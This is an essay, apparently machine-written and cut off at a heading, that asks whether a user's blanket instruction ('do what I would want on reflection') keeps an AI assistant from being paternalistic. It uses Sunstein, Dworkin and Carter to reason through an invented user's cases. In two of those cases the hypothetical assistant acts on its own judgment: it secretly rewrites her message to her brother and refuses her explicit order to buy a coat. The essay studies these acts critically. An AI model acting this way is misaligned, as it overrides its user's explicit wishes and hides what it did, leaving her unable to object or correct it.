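# Consent to delegated judgment as an answer to the charge of AI paternalism

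## What is the paternalism charge against an assistant that acts on a user's deeper interests?

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. Examples include seatbelt laws and a doctor keeping a grave diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. Philosophers have long debated paternalism, mainly by states and doctors, and AI assistants raise a new kind of case. An assistant here is a program, usually running on a large language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it), that answers a person's questions and also acts for her by sending messages, comparing prices and placing orders.

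An AI assistant can act on what the user says, or on its own estimate of what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Designers who choose the estimate face the charge of paternalism. One reply is that the user consented by telling the assistant to judge for her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a general version of this reply, arguing that deciding to let someone else decide is itself a choice that deserves respect. How well the reply answers the charge depends on what the charge is and what the user agreed to.

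### Stated wishes and deeper interests

Few researchers want an assistant that follows every instruction literally. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) discusses King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, alongside a software agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by circling to collect points, without ever finishing the race. He then lists what an assistant could track: a person's instructions, the intentions she expresses through them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective well-being, or moral values.

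A person's deeper interests, which some writers call idealized preferences, are what she would want if she were well informed and had reflected. They correspond to the informed preferences on Gabriel's list, and they can differ from her well-being. A smoker who knows the risks, has thought them over and still wants to smoke has no deeper interest in quitting, even if smoking damages her lungs. Gabriel makes the general point by citing Hume, who held that someone can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any end, including a self-destructive one.

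*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for acting on deeper interests. It shows that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better for her than one that follows her literal order. This advantage depends on a sound model of her, and the robot performs worse when it is wrong about which features of the world she cares about or how rational she is. The paper favours robots that decide when to obey but err towards obedience. Observed behaviour is not a safe substitute for the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through choices and clicks are not enough, since they may be misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances.

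A person's deeper interests may not always contain an answer. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses *v* for the way a person values possible lives in light of her informed, considered plans, and *u* for any other preference she might choose by, such as a strong passing desire. Choosing a pencil by *u* is harmless, but when the choice is momentous and *u* diverges from *v*, London and Heidari speak of a breakdown in her agency. However, *v* gives each way of living a list of scores, one for each thing she cares about, and ranks one life above another only if it scores at least as well on every item and better on at least one. It may therefore not rank a quiet job near family against an exciting one abroad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on psychology to make a similar point, that people act under several layers of preference at once, from immediate temptations through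 goals to abstract values, and that these layers can conflict. An assistant that picks between two unranked options is adding a preference of its own, or its designers', to the user's deeper interests.

### Ruth's three cases

Ruth, an invented user, has had an assistant handle her calendar, mail and shopping for a year. Tired of its questions, she types, "you know me, do what I would want on reflection". She never withdraws the instruction. It is a standing delegation, a permission given once that covers many later decisions.

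Some weeks later, Ruth's phone contract runs out and the assistant picks a new plan. She has never thought about phone plans, so the choice doesn't go against her wishes. This is gap-filling, in which the assistant decides something the user has left open.

Next she writes an angry message to her brother and asks the assistant to send it as written. The assistant softens two sentences that it expects her to regret, sends the message and does not mention the change. This is an unannounced departure, in which the assistant does something other than what the user asked, based on its reading of her interests, without telling her. Language models already depart from instructions in more ordinary ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021, and found that the models significantly altered the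 meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. The result does not suggest that the models were acting in the writers' interests, so it is not evidence of paternalism, but it does mean that a user who asks for light edits cannot assume that the model has kept her meaning.

Finally, Ruth asks the assistant to order a coat that costs most of a month's pay. It has a year of her messages about saving for a flat, and it refuses. This is an override, in which the assistant, for the user's own good, acts against or refuses to carry out her explicit present instruction. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants owe their users a fiduciary duty, the loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary. It discusses a similar case, in which a user asks for tips on the best vape and an assistant with such a duty might plausibly decline because vaping is bad for her. The paper takes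 the worry about autonomy seriously but denies that the duty must make an assistant overbearing. It concedes that it is hard to say which harms the assistant should prevent and which risks it should leave to the user.

### When the acts count as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something when:

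- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the first party does this without the other's consent;
- the first party does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) already applies Dworkin's account to AI systems that act for a user. Some of Ruth's cases fit that account better than others.

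The phone plan is the doubtful case, because it is unclear what the assistant interfered with. Dworkin discusses a similar example, in which a father who distrusts one child's money sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim on the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty. Ruth does end up with a contract she has not read, but gap-filling may well escape the charge without any appeal to consent. The message does face the charge, because Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference, and Ruth now has a false belief about what her brother has read. Refusing to help with the coat may also count as interference, since Dworkin's definition covers omissions. A defender could reply that Ruth can buy the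 coat herself, but that defence weakens as she depends more on the assistant, and if it makes all her payments, refusing comes close to preventing the purchase.

The motive condition is hard to apply to an assistant, because it is debatable whether a program believes anything. Critics can direct the charge at the company instead, much as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* places the fiduciary duty on the firms that design and deploy assistants. A firm whose assistant refuses risky purchases purely to avoid complaints may annoy its customers, but under this condition it is not being paternalistic.

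An assistant can still be paternalistic when the values it serves are Ruth's own. Ben-Moshe explains why in *Internal and External Paternalism*. His central case is Mr. R., a rider paralysed from the neck down, who has full decisional capacity and asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request because she thinks Mr. R. is not himself. She appeals to his own standard, but she would still be overriding a competent man for his own good. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, as opposed to external paternalism, which measures a person against values they don't hold. He thinks the internal kind is easier to justify, particularly when the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating. He also warns that whoever practises it may be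 projecting their own values onto someone else's "true self". An assistant could do the same if it read its designer's idea of a good life into a year of Ruth's mail.

Critics are most troubled that the user may never notice. An act can meet Dworkin's consent condition without her objecting, since she may be unaware of what is happening and so neither consent nor refuse. Ruth is in this position with the message. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, but it counts hidden normative beliefs among the ways its own programme could become paternalistic. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested an assistant on 20 scenarios in which a user faces a choice. Two judges marked whether it told her which option to take without laying out the trade-off. It did so in at most 3 percent of answers when its memory held neutral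 notes about the user, more often when the notes contained cues for brevity, and most often when the experimenters had planted a preference in its memory. Because the preference is in memory, the user does not see why the assistant chose for her. The experiment was small and tested answers rather than actions, but Ruth's assistant relies on the same mechanism.

Letting Ruth approve the final message would help only partly. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use something an AI wrote does not by itself give a person control over what it does. If she had pressed "send" on the softened message without rereading it, she would have been little better off.

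Calling an act paternalistic does not by itself condemn it, and philosophers differ over how much paternalism they would allow. A soft paternalist would interfere only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop her even if she is. A weak paternalist would interfere with the means she has chosen when they are likely to defeat her own ends, while a strong paternalist would also interfere with ends that are mistaken or irrational. On the soft view, the assistant may ask Ruth whether she remembers the flat, but must buy the coat if she still wants it. Refusing because the coat would wreck her savings plan is weak paternalism, provided the flat is still what she wants most. Refusing because it is irrational to care that much about clothes is strong paternalism. The two distinctions are independent, so refusing the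 coat for the sake of her savings plan can be both weak and hard if Ruth knows exactly how the purchase will affect the plan and orders it anyway.

London and Heidari set a demanding test for justified paternalism, drawn mostly from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A man deep in conversation steps onto the downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend drags him off. The friend acts rightly because she knows what he would choose if he were paying attention, he is ignorant of a fact that would change his mind, she has no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is proportionate to the mistake. Ruth's assistant had time to write her one line about the message and one about the coat, so both acts fail this test, and only her consent could justify them.

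### The consent answer

Current proposals already use consent to answer the paternalism charge. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's underlying motivations from their interactions and generates actions to match. It names paternalism as a risk and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, go further and distinguish help from imposition by whether the user has authorized it. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

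Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that providers should offer at least one mode that optimizes for long-term well-being rather than approval in the moment. Users would opt in, choose whether they want a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, get a short reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and keep the power to overrule it. Even so, the paper concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and the framing of the interface still steer people. Its safeguards are also more than Ruth has. The assistant gave her no reason when it changed her message, and it would not let her overrule it on the coat. Her defence of the assistant, if she wanted to give one, would have to rest on the permission alone:

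1. An act is paternalistic only if it lacks the consent of the person it affects.
2. Ruth consented to her assistant's doing what she would want on reflection.
3. Choosing the phone plan, softening the message and refusing the coat were each what she would want on reflection.
4. So Ruth consented to each of these acts.
5. So none of them was paternalistic.

The first premise comes from Dworkin's definition. The argument doesn't depend on denying his other two conditions, that the assistant interfered and that it did so for Ruth's good. Ben-Moshe gives the argument some support. He writes that once a person recognizes the authority of her true or ideal self, she is consenting to whatever that self would recommend, and paternalism is no longer at issue. Ruth's instruction seems to be such a recognition, though she gave it weeks or more before the acts it is supposed to cover. The third premise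 is a factual claim about Ruth, which the assistant may have got wrong.

The objection is that Ruth gave blanket consent, agreeing to whatever the assistant decided without having any particular act in mind or much idea of what it might do. Consent that broad and uninformed cannot entitle the assistant to override her later, when she tells it plainly what she wants.

The dispute is therefore mainly about the step to line 4, from agreeing to a standard to agreeing to everything the assistant does under it. The step looks harmless for the phone plan, since Ruth had expressed no other wish. She had expressed one about the message and the coat, so in those cases the assistant has to put an old general instruction ahead of a new specific one. A more cautious defender could give up line 5 and say that refusing the coat was paternalistic but justified, because Ruth had permitted it. That argument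 still requires her permission to have covered the coat.

London and Heidari describe an arrangement in which the scope of consent is clear. Before going out, a man who knows that he sends regrettable emails when drunk installs software that will block them. He sets up the restriction himself to prevent a specific behaviour he can foresee, and it is limited in duration and extent. Ruth also set up her arrangement herself, but she specified no behaviour or end date.

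## Why does Sunstein think that refusing to decide for people can be paternalistic?

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, an article in the *Duke Law Journal*, argues that the line between making people choose and treating them paternalistically is often illusory. Some people would rather not choose, and an institution that makes them choose for their own good overrides that decision. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to do what she would want on reflection, and it replies that these decisions are hers and that making them will be good for her, then sends her a list of eleven phone plans. Many people would call this respectful, since every choice stays with her, but on Sunstein's argument it overrides her decision not to choose. If he is right, designers cannot escape the charge of paternalism just by handing every question back to the user.

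### The choice not to choose

People have many reasons to leave a decision to someone else. They may lack time or attention, know too little about the subject, distrust their own biases, or want to avoid regret and blame if things go badly. Sunstein's examples include health and retirement plans, which many people would gladly let a trusted institution choose for them, and some would pay for the service. Sunstein (2015), in *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?*, applies the argument to medicine and distinguishes delegating a decision from simply not choosing. A man who asks an adviser to fill in his pension forms, unlike one who keeps putting them off, has chosen who will decide. This is a second-order choice, meaning a choice about how to make other choices or who makes them.

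To show that blocking such a choice can be paternalistic, Sunstein (2017) restates his argument in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* and looks for what definitions of paternalism have in common. He notes that they differ but finds a common theme: an institution does not believe that people's choices will promote their welfare, and it takes steps to influence or alter those choices for their own good. This is wider than Dworkin's definition. It covers influence as well as interference, and it does not mention consent. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level to improve its customers' diets is therefore paternalistic under this definition, even though nobody has lost any liberty.

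He then turns the usual objections to paternalism against the people who insist on choice. One is John Stuart Mill's objection about welfare, that people know their own circumstances far better than any outsider, who has only general presumptions. Sunstein applies this to Jones, who expects to choose his retirement plan badly and would prefer a default that a specialist has picked. If Jones is the best judge of his own interests, he should also be the best judge of whether choosing his own plan serves them. Smith is busy and would rather focus on what matters most to her than on health insurance or her computer's privacy settings. Anyone who makes her choose on the grounds that choosing is good for her is claiming to know her interests better than she does.

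Mill's point does not fully support Sunstein's argument. Jones knows that he is bad at comparing pensions and hates doing it, but whether a particular specialist will do better depends on the specialist, and Jones may have no idea how that specialist earns a commission. Similarly, Ruth knows best how tired she is of her assistant's questions, but she knows much less about how it turns a year of mail into a judgment about what she wants.

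Sunstein accepts that choosing not to choose can be a mistake. Jones may be overreacting to one recent bad experience. He may also suffer from present bias, giving too much weight to the trouble of learning about pensions now and too little to the benefits later, so that one decision leaves him worse off many times over. A standing delegation is open to the same mistake. Sunstein replies that for people who reject paternalism, such worries are usually a reason to give Jones better information, not to block his choice. He sees no general reason to think that the choice to delegate is especially prone to error. Because people tend to be overconfident, it may even be especially likely to be right. He cites research by Simona Botti and Christopher Hsee suggesting that people underestimate how long choosing takes and overestimate what they gain from it. But that research concerns people who bear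 the effort of choosing, and an assistant that removes nearly all of that effort could tempt them to delegate too much.

The other objection to paternalism is about autonomy. On this view, people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, and taking a choice away from an adult treats her like a child. Sunstein's example is Winston, who decides to let someone else handle his health insurance, energy provider and credit card plan. Refusing to respect that decision seems more insulting to Winston than respectful. Everyone faces more decisions than they can attend to, and choosing which few to make themselves is one way people run their own lives. Sunstein calls it "at least plausible" that respect for autonomy requires respect for people's decisions about when to choose, but he makes an exception for choices that give freedom itself away.

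Sunstein uses the term "choice-requiring paternalism" for making people choose, for their own good, when they would rather not. The motive is part of the definition, so an assistant that asks Ruth whether she often travels abroad because it needs the answer to pick a phone plan is not being paternalistic. Nor is a shoe shop that waits for its customers to pick their own shoes, and Sunstein points out that markets require active choices most of the time. He does not condemn all choice-requiring paternalism, but he claims that it needs a justification, as other kinds of paternalism do.

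That conclusion only partly helps a defender of Ruth's assistant. It shows that refusing the permission she gave would have needed a defence, but what the assistant does after accepting it may also need one. Sunstein also extends the argument to people who have made no explicit choice but would choose not to choose if someone asked them. Whatever its merits for employers and hospitals, that extension cannot help with the consent answer. A prediction that Ruth would agree is not her agreement, so a defender has to rely on what she typed.

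### Asking whether someone wants to choose

In his paper on health, Sunstein sorts the methods institutions use to make people choose, which vary in how much pressure they apply. A state can punish people who refuse, as Australia does with civil penalties for not voting. An institution can withhold one thing until a person makes a choice about another, such as a driving licence until they say whether they want to be an organ donor. Or a seller can provide nothing until the customer picks something, as restaurants do. The pressure depends largely on how badly the person needs what the institution is withholding. An assistant that stopped sorting Ruth's mail until she chose a phone plan would be putting heavy pressure on her if she could no longer manage the mail without it.

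Sunstein prefers what he calls simplified active choosing, in which an institution asks people whether they want to choose and lets them rely on a default if they do not. A doctor might ask a patient whether she would like to decide among the treatments or go with the standard approach. The patient learns that she has a choice, which she might never have noticed if the doctor had silently applied a default, and she can still decline to make it. A company could ask its customers the same question about privacy settings or electricity suppliers.

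Sunstein classifies simplified active choosing as libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to go another way. Requiring people to choose is nonlibertarian paternalism. Even simplified active choosing asks a question of people who may not want to be asked anything, and Sunstein concedes that someone who dislikes choosing may dislike this choice as much as any other. He thinks the standard objections to paternalism still apply to it, but with less force.

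The assistant could easily have used this method for the phone contract by writing, "Your contract is ending. Do you want to compare plans, or shall I pick one?" If Ruth had told it to pick, she would clearly have agreed to its choosing a phone plan. Her general instruction is like an answer to that question given once and permanently, for every subject. Sunstein's patient knows much more about what she is accepting, because her doctor has named the subject and there is a standard treatment that other patients have received. There is no standard version of what Ruth would want on reflection.

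The assistant could ask Ruth once about each kind of decision, such as groceries, subscriptions or personal messages. Asking about every small purchase would bring back the constant questions that tired her out. She would answer perhaps a dozen questions, and her answers would show which decisions she is happy to hand over completely and which she still wants to make herself. She might well have handed over the phone plan and kept the letters to her brother.

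### Delegation as a second-order decision

Sunstein's argument draws on an account of delegation that he developed in the 1990s with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998; published in *Ethics* in 1999) study the strategies that people adopt in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. Someone on a diet may adopt a rule against dessert, a couple unsure about marriage may take the small step of living together first, and a shopper who faces forty kinds of toothpaste may just grab one. Delegating the decision to somebody else is another such strategy.

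Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit compare the strategies by when the thinking happens and who does it. A good rule takes a lot of thought to write and very little to apply. Grabbing a toothpaste takes hardly any thought at any stage. Delegation usually takes little thought from the delegator beforehand, and the delegate does the thinking when a decision comes up. Delegating makes sense when the delegator finds the decision burdensome or is likely to get it wrong, and when a trustworthy delegate is available.

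They also list reasons to limit delegation. The delegate may resent the work, and handing it over may be unfair, as when a husband leaves all decisions about the household and the children to his wife. Using software removes much of this restraint on delegating. If Ruth had asked a friend to choose her phone plan, her groceries and every birthday present, he would soon have protested, which would have made her think about which decisions she needed to hand over. Her assistant takes on everything at once, so nothing prompts her to limit what she delegates.

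A delegate can also take shortcuts. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention delegates who follow a rule, pass the decision to somebody else, or toss a coin. When Ruth's assistant picks a phone plan, it may have weighed her habits carefully, or it may have taken the cheapest plan on the first comparison site it found. She asked it to judge what she would want on reflection, and she can't easily tell whether it did.

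This is a version of what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of making sure that someone who acts for you serves your interests. The paper describes several ways for delegators to keep control. They can treat the delegate as an adviser and make the final decision themselves, object when things seem to be going wrong, overturn a particular decision, or end the arrangement. Sometimes it is enough that the delegate knows the delegator could end it. All of these depend on the delegator finding out what the delegate is doing. When the assistant softened Ruth's message to her brother without telling her, she could still object, but she didn't know there was anything to object to.

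Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit write that paternalism "can be seen as arising whenever there is delegation without consent". This seems to support the consent answer, because Ruth did consent. However, the remark comes in a passage about prisoners, young children and others who lose their decisions to someone else without being asked what they want. It does not imply that consent of any kind, however vague, is enough to keep paternalism out.

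### Decision costs and error costs

To decide between choosing and delegating, Sunstein proposes comparing the costs of decisions with the costs of errors. The cost of a decision includes time, money, boredom and anxiety. The cost of errors depends on how many there are and how bad they are. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit offer the rough generalization that rational people try to make the sum of these two costs as small as possible. For a run of similar choices, the sum is:

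total cost = number of choices × (cost of deciding + error rate × cost of an error)

A made-up example shows how the answer can change with the stakes. Suppose Ruth faces 200 small choices a year. Each takes $1 worth of her time and effort, and a mistake costs her $5. She errs in 10 percent of cases and her assistant in 6 percent. She also faces one large choice. Making it takes $100 worth of effort, and a mistake costs her $10,000. She has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, and the assistant has a 7 percent chance. Letting the assistant decide takes her no effort in either case.

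| Invented example | Ruth decides | The assistant decides |
|---|---|---|
| 200 small choices | $200 for deciding + $100 for errors = $300 | $60 for errors |
| One choice with $10,000 at stake | $100 for deciding + $500 for errors = $600 | $700 for errors |

On these figures, Ruth should delegate the small choices and keep the large one. Most of what she saves on the small choices is effort, so the assistant could err in as many as 30 percent of cases, three times her own rate, before she would be better off deciding for herself. On the large choice, a difference of two percentage points in accuracy outweighs the effort she would save. But if making that choice were so painful that it was as bad for her as losing more than $200, she should delegate it too, even though the assistant is more likely to be wrong. Sunstein makes a similar point about patients, who may be under great stress and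 want someone else to decide for that reason.

The example leaves out the checks Ruth may want to make on the assistant's work. If checking a small choice costs her a dollar, the same as making it, she spends $200 a year on checks, and her saving falls from $240 to $100 even if she catches every mistake and reverses it for free. The example also leaves out the time she spends setting up the delegation. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, can be burdensome enough to rule delegation out.

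The sum also leaves out things that are harder to quantify. It gives errors of the same size equal weight. In the example, the assistant makes 12 mistakes a year where Ruth would make 20. If all 12 favoured a retailer that pays the assistant's maker, Ruth would have a complaint that she could never have about her own scattered slips, even though the assistant made fewer mistakes. The sum also needs a standard for what counts as an error. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit leave that standard open, defining an error as a suboptimal outcome by whatever criteria one uses. Price and coverage are enough to judge a phone plan. Counting mistakes in a letter to a brother requires a judgment about Ruth's deeper interests, which the assistant makes in her arrangement.

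The sum does not include consent, so an assistant that secretly took over Ruth's 200 small choices would produce the same $60 as one that she had asked. If she handed over the $10,000 choice, the figures would suggest that she had made a mistake, and someone who cared only about costs might then make her choose for herself despite her permission. That would be choice-requiring paternalism with a welfare justification. The sum helps to tell whether a delegation is wise, but we need another argument to show that the delegation gives the delegate permission.

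Even as a guide to wise delegation, the sum gives little support to overrides. When Ruth orders the coat, she has already decided, so a refusal saves her no effort. It probably creates more work for her, because she has to argue with the assistant or buy the coat somewhere else. Saving effort was the main advantage in the small choices. Without it, the assistant can justify refusing only if it is more likely than Ruth to be right about a purchase she has just considered. It might be, if she is tired or has forgotten about the flat, but the critic of paternalism doubts that the assistant is the better judge of what she wants.

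### How far Sunstein's argument reaches

Sunstein limits his argument by allowing that requiring people to choose may be right where it matters that they learn and form their own preferences. People develop both skills and preferences by choosing. Someone who has always let others pick her food or her investments may have no settled preferences for a delegate to follow. People can also lose abilities that they stop using. Mill made the same point in *On Liberty*, where he compared the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use.

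When people lose abilities by delegating, the sum of costs makes delegation look more valuable. Suppose that after some years of delegation Ruth has grown worse at small choices and now errs in 15 percent of them instead of 10. Deciding for herself would cost her $350 a year instead of $300, while the assistant still costs her $60. Delegation now appears to save her $290, which is $50 more than before, although the assistant has not improved. A firm that measured its product's value this way would report a rising benefit to users who were becoming less able to do without it. A fair comparison has to include how well Ruth would choose now if she had kept choosing for herself, which neither she nor the firm can easily observe.

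Some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation. Sunstein's exception for choices that give freedom away covers extreme cases, such as the slavery contracts that Mill would not enforce. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit add more ordinary ones. They think that a judge may be abdicating her authority if she leaves certain powers to her clerks, and that a parent who leaves a child's alcohol problem to the other parent may be dodging a shared responsibility. In these cases the person has a duty to decide, and handing the decision to someone with better judgment does not fulfil it. The same can be true of personal messages. If Ruth owes her brother an honest account of why she is angry, two sentences softened by her assistant may serve her interests without giving him that account.

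Choosing not to choose differs from precommitment, and this difference matters most for Ruth's case. Precommitment means binding oneself against a later temptation, as the man with the email software did before he went drinking. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people who fear temptation usually bind themselves with rules, such as a former smoker's flat ban on cigarettes. They expect to have a strong view later and want someone to stop them from acting on it, whereas a person who chooses not to choose usually expects to have no strong view or not to care. An assistant that refuses Ruth the coat because of an earlier instruction needs a reason to hold her to it against her present wish, and the cases of Jones, Smith and Winston do not provide one.

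Sunstein's examples mostly leave people a way out. The patient who chose the standard treatment can change her mind, and the employee with a default pension can switch to another plan. Jones, Smith and Winston all want someone else to make a decision, but none of them later tries to make it and finds that the delegate will not listen. The examples of people deliberately giving up a way out come from the earlier work on second-order decisions. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention trustees, who often have full authority over what they manage, and a dieting teenager who lets an older sibling or a friend decide whether and when he may have dessert. The teenager comes closest to Ruth, since he may well ask for cake and be refused. But the sibling controls little beyond dessert, and the teenager knows what he has handed over and why, whereas Ruth did not mention coats or money in her instruction.

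This makes Sunstein's argument much better support for gap-filling than for override. When the assistant picks a phone plan, it carries out the only wish Ruth has expressed about phone plans, which is that somebody else should deal with them. If it had insisted, for her own good, that she choose, that would have been choice-requiring paternalism. When she orders the coat, she has already made a choice, and buying it would not force another on her. The assistant therefore cannot defend its refusal by saying that the alternative was also paternalistic. The refusal fits Sunstein's definition of paternalism, because the assistant doubts that her choice will promote her welfare and blocks it for her own good.

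A defender could reply that buying the coat would disregard Ruth's earlier choice to have the assistant follow her reflective wishes. But disregarding a choice is not always paternalistic. An assistant that buys the coat because she asked for it is following her newer, more specific instruction, without judging that the earlier one was bad for her. That might be a mistake, but the defender would have to show why the earlier instruction should take priority.

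The unannounced departure falls between the two. Ruth had decided what the message should say, so the assistant was not filling a gap, but it did send a message and did not refuse her outright. Sunstein's examples leave people a way out, which Ruth's case lacks. If she had seen the new version before it was sent, she could have told the assistant to restore her two sentences, but she can't do that once her brother has read it.

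### Choice engines and the habit of agreeing

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) applies these ideas to "choice engines", AI tools that help consumers choose better when they lack information or suffer from behavioural biases. He is concerned with internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. A driver who compares cars by their sticker prices and ignores ten years of fuel bills is imposing such a cost. An engine could show her each car's total cost for her own mileage. Because consumers care about different things, he wants a high degree of both personalization and freedom of choice.

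Sunstein's later work on choice engines relies on a different justification. In the Duke article, the institution may decide because the person would rather not. A choice engine is justified because it corrects her mistakes while leaving the final choice to her. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, considers engines that the law authorizes or even requires, and a user who encounters an engine because of a statute has not chosen not to choose. He argues that such engines can preserve autonomy while helping people to overcome their biases, and in Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, he adds that they can respect people's dignity. The user is protected by her freedom to choose something else, and an assistant that simply refuses her explicit order removes that protection.

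Sunstein does say that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of externalities, or harms to other people. An engine might make a driver consider the pollution from her car. This doesn't set a precedent for refusing Ruth the coat, because paternalism concerns a person's own good, and a requirement that protects other people needs a different justification.

Sunstein worries about who will run these engines. Badly informed or self-interested operators might exploit consumers' ignorance and biases, and the engines might be deceptive or manipulative, so he calls for legal safeguards. The engines may also be biased, either in familiar human ways or in new ways that nobody can anticipate. These warnings concern Ruth's consent as well as her welfare, because she agreed to an assistant that would follow her reflective wishes, and if it quietly favours its maker's partners,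 it is acting outside that agreement.

A critic might accept all these safeguards and still object to the engine. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and philosophy, makes this objection in *Brave New Nudge*. The essay imagines a system that can tell a person's hunger from her boredom and rearranges a menu so that she is more likely to order what she would choose if she were thinking clearly. Every dish remains available. The essay then extends the system to cars, insurance, medical treatment and career moves. The person can always overrule it, but it is right so often that overruling it begins to feel like pride, and it is so convenient that she stops wanting to. She gradually loses the judgment she would need to overrule it.

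Sunstein treats learning as a benefit of choosing that someone might weigh against the effort it takes. The Cosmos Institute's example suggests that losing abilities also undermines the safeguard he relies on, because a right to overrule the assistant protects Ruth only as long as she can tell when it is wrong and still cares enough to act.

But Ruth's no longer overruling the assistant does not prove that her judgment has withered. People rarely check a calculator's sums, and they are usually right not to. Ruth may accept everything the assistant picks because its picks are good, or because she no longer notices when they are bad, and her record of accepted choices would look the same either way. A firm could find out which by occasionally showing consenting users a recommendation that is clearly wrong for them, without letting the purchase go through, and counting how many catch it. If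 they catch most of these, they are still able to refuse bad picks, even if they seldom do. A user who accepts a phone plan with no coverage in her own street has the option to refuse but is in no position to use it.

Sunstein's simplified active choosing offers a partial remedy if the assistant asks more than once whether the user wants to delegate. It could ask Ruth every few months whether she still wants it to choose her phone plans, and show her what it chose and what it turned down. That would give her some practice in judging with little effort. It would help least with the choices she has delegated longest, because she may have little basis for an answer except that nothing has visibly gone wrong.

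## Does consent given in advance make a later interference non-paternalistic?

Ruth's permission could help her assistant in two ways, which people often confuse. Her consent may mean that the act is not paternalistic at all, or it may justify the act even though it is still paternalistic.

Suppose a smoker asks her flatmate to hide her cigarettes, and he does. If her consent makes the act non-paternalistic, he has simply done what she asked, and nobody has to weigh her health against her liberty. If her consent only justifies the act, he has still interfered with her for her own good, and her request is one reason in favour of doing so. That reason might be strong enough to justify hiding a packet but not locking her in the flat. The difference matters mainly when she changes her mind and wants the cigarettes back.

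Consent at the time of the act is the easy case. In *Paternalism and Consent*, the legal philosopher Husak describes a four-year-old, Billy, who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream. His father decides to withhold the ice cream until the vegetables are gone. Husak thinks that if Billy were precocious enough to see the point and agree, his father would have persuaded him and would not need to treat him paternalistically. The case is hard when a person consents at one time and objects at another, as Ruth does when she gives her general instruction and then orders the coat.

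### Carter's conditions

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argues that paternalism is justified by actual consent. She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone's action or state, attempted or successful, mainly to protect or promote that person's welfare. Unlike Gerald Dworkin's definition, hers doesn't mention consent, so an act can be paternalistic even though the person agreed to it, and the agreement is what justifies it. Her account rests on a theory of rights in which people have a right against interference that they can give up by consenting.

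Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a critical reply, quotes the core of her condition. An interference meets it in either of two ways:

- before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it;
- after the interference, the person explicitly consents to it, or is disposed to consent if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information.

In her earlier master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) holds that consent of this kind is necessary for justified paternalism. She holds that it is also sufficient, unless someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences or it rests on missing information or a logical error.

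Ruth's instruction is weak prior consent by these criteria. Carter asks for explicit consent to the intervention, and Ruth never mentioned refusing purchases or rewriting letters. A user who had typed "don't let me spend more than $200 on clothes" would have come much closer to giving that consent. Ruth also lacked relevant information, since she did not know that the assistant might change her messages without telling her.

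A defender might therefore rely on what Ruth would say afterwards. That part of Carter's condition is easy to meet, because a disposition to consent is enough. If Ruth would accept the softened message on learning about it, nobody ever has to tell her. Secrecy was the most troubling feature of that case, and the condition allows it to continue. The exception for warped preferences helps a little, since an assistant that had spent a year telling Ruth how impulsive she was could not fairly rely on her later agreeing that it had been right to step in.

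Carter doesn't fully separate the two claims about consent. Near the end of her article, she considers a majority that wants something like public health insurance. She writes that complying with their wishes is non-paternalistic because nobody forces them at any time to do something they do not want to do. Van De Veer finds this remark curious because Carter has been using consent to justify paternalism, and here consent seems to remove the paternalism. One way to reconcile the two uses of consent is to stress "at any time". If people are willing throughout, there is no coercion to justify, but if they object at the moment of interference, consent from some other time can at most justify the coercion.

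### Approval after the fact

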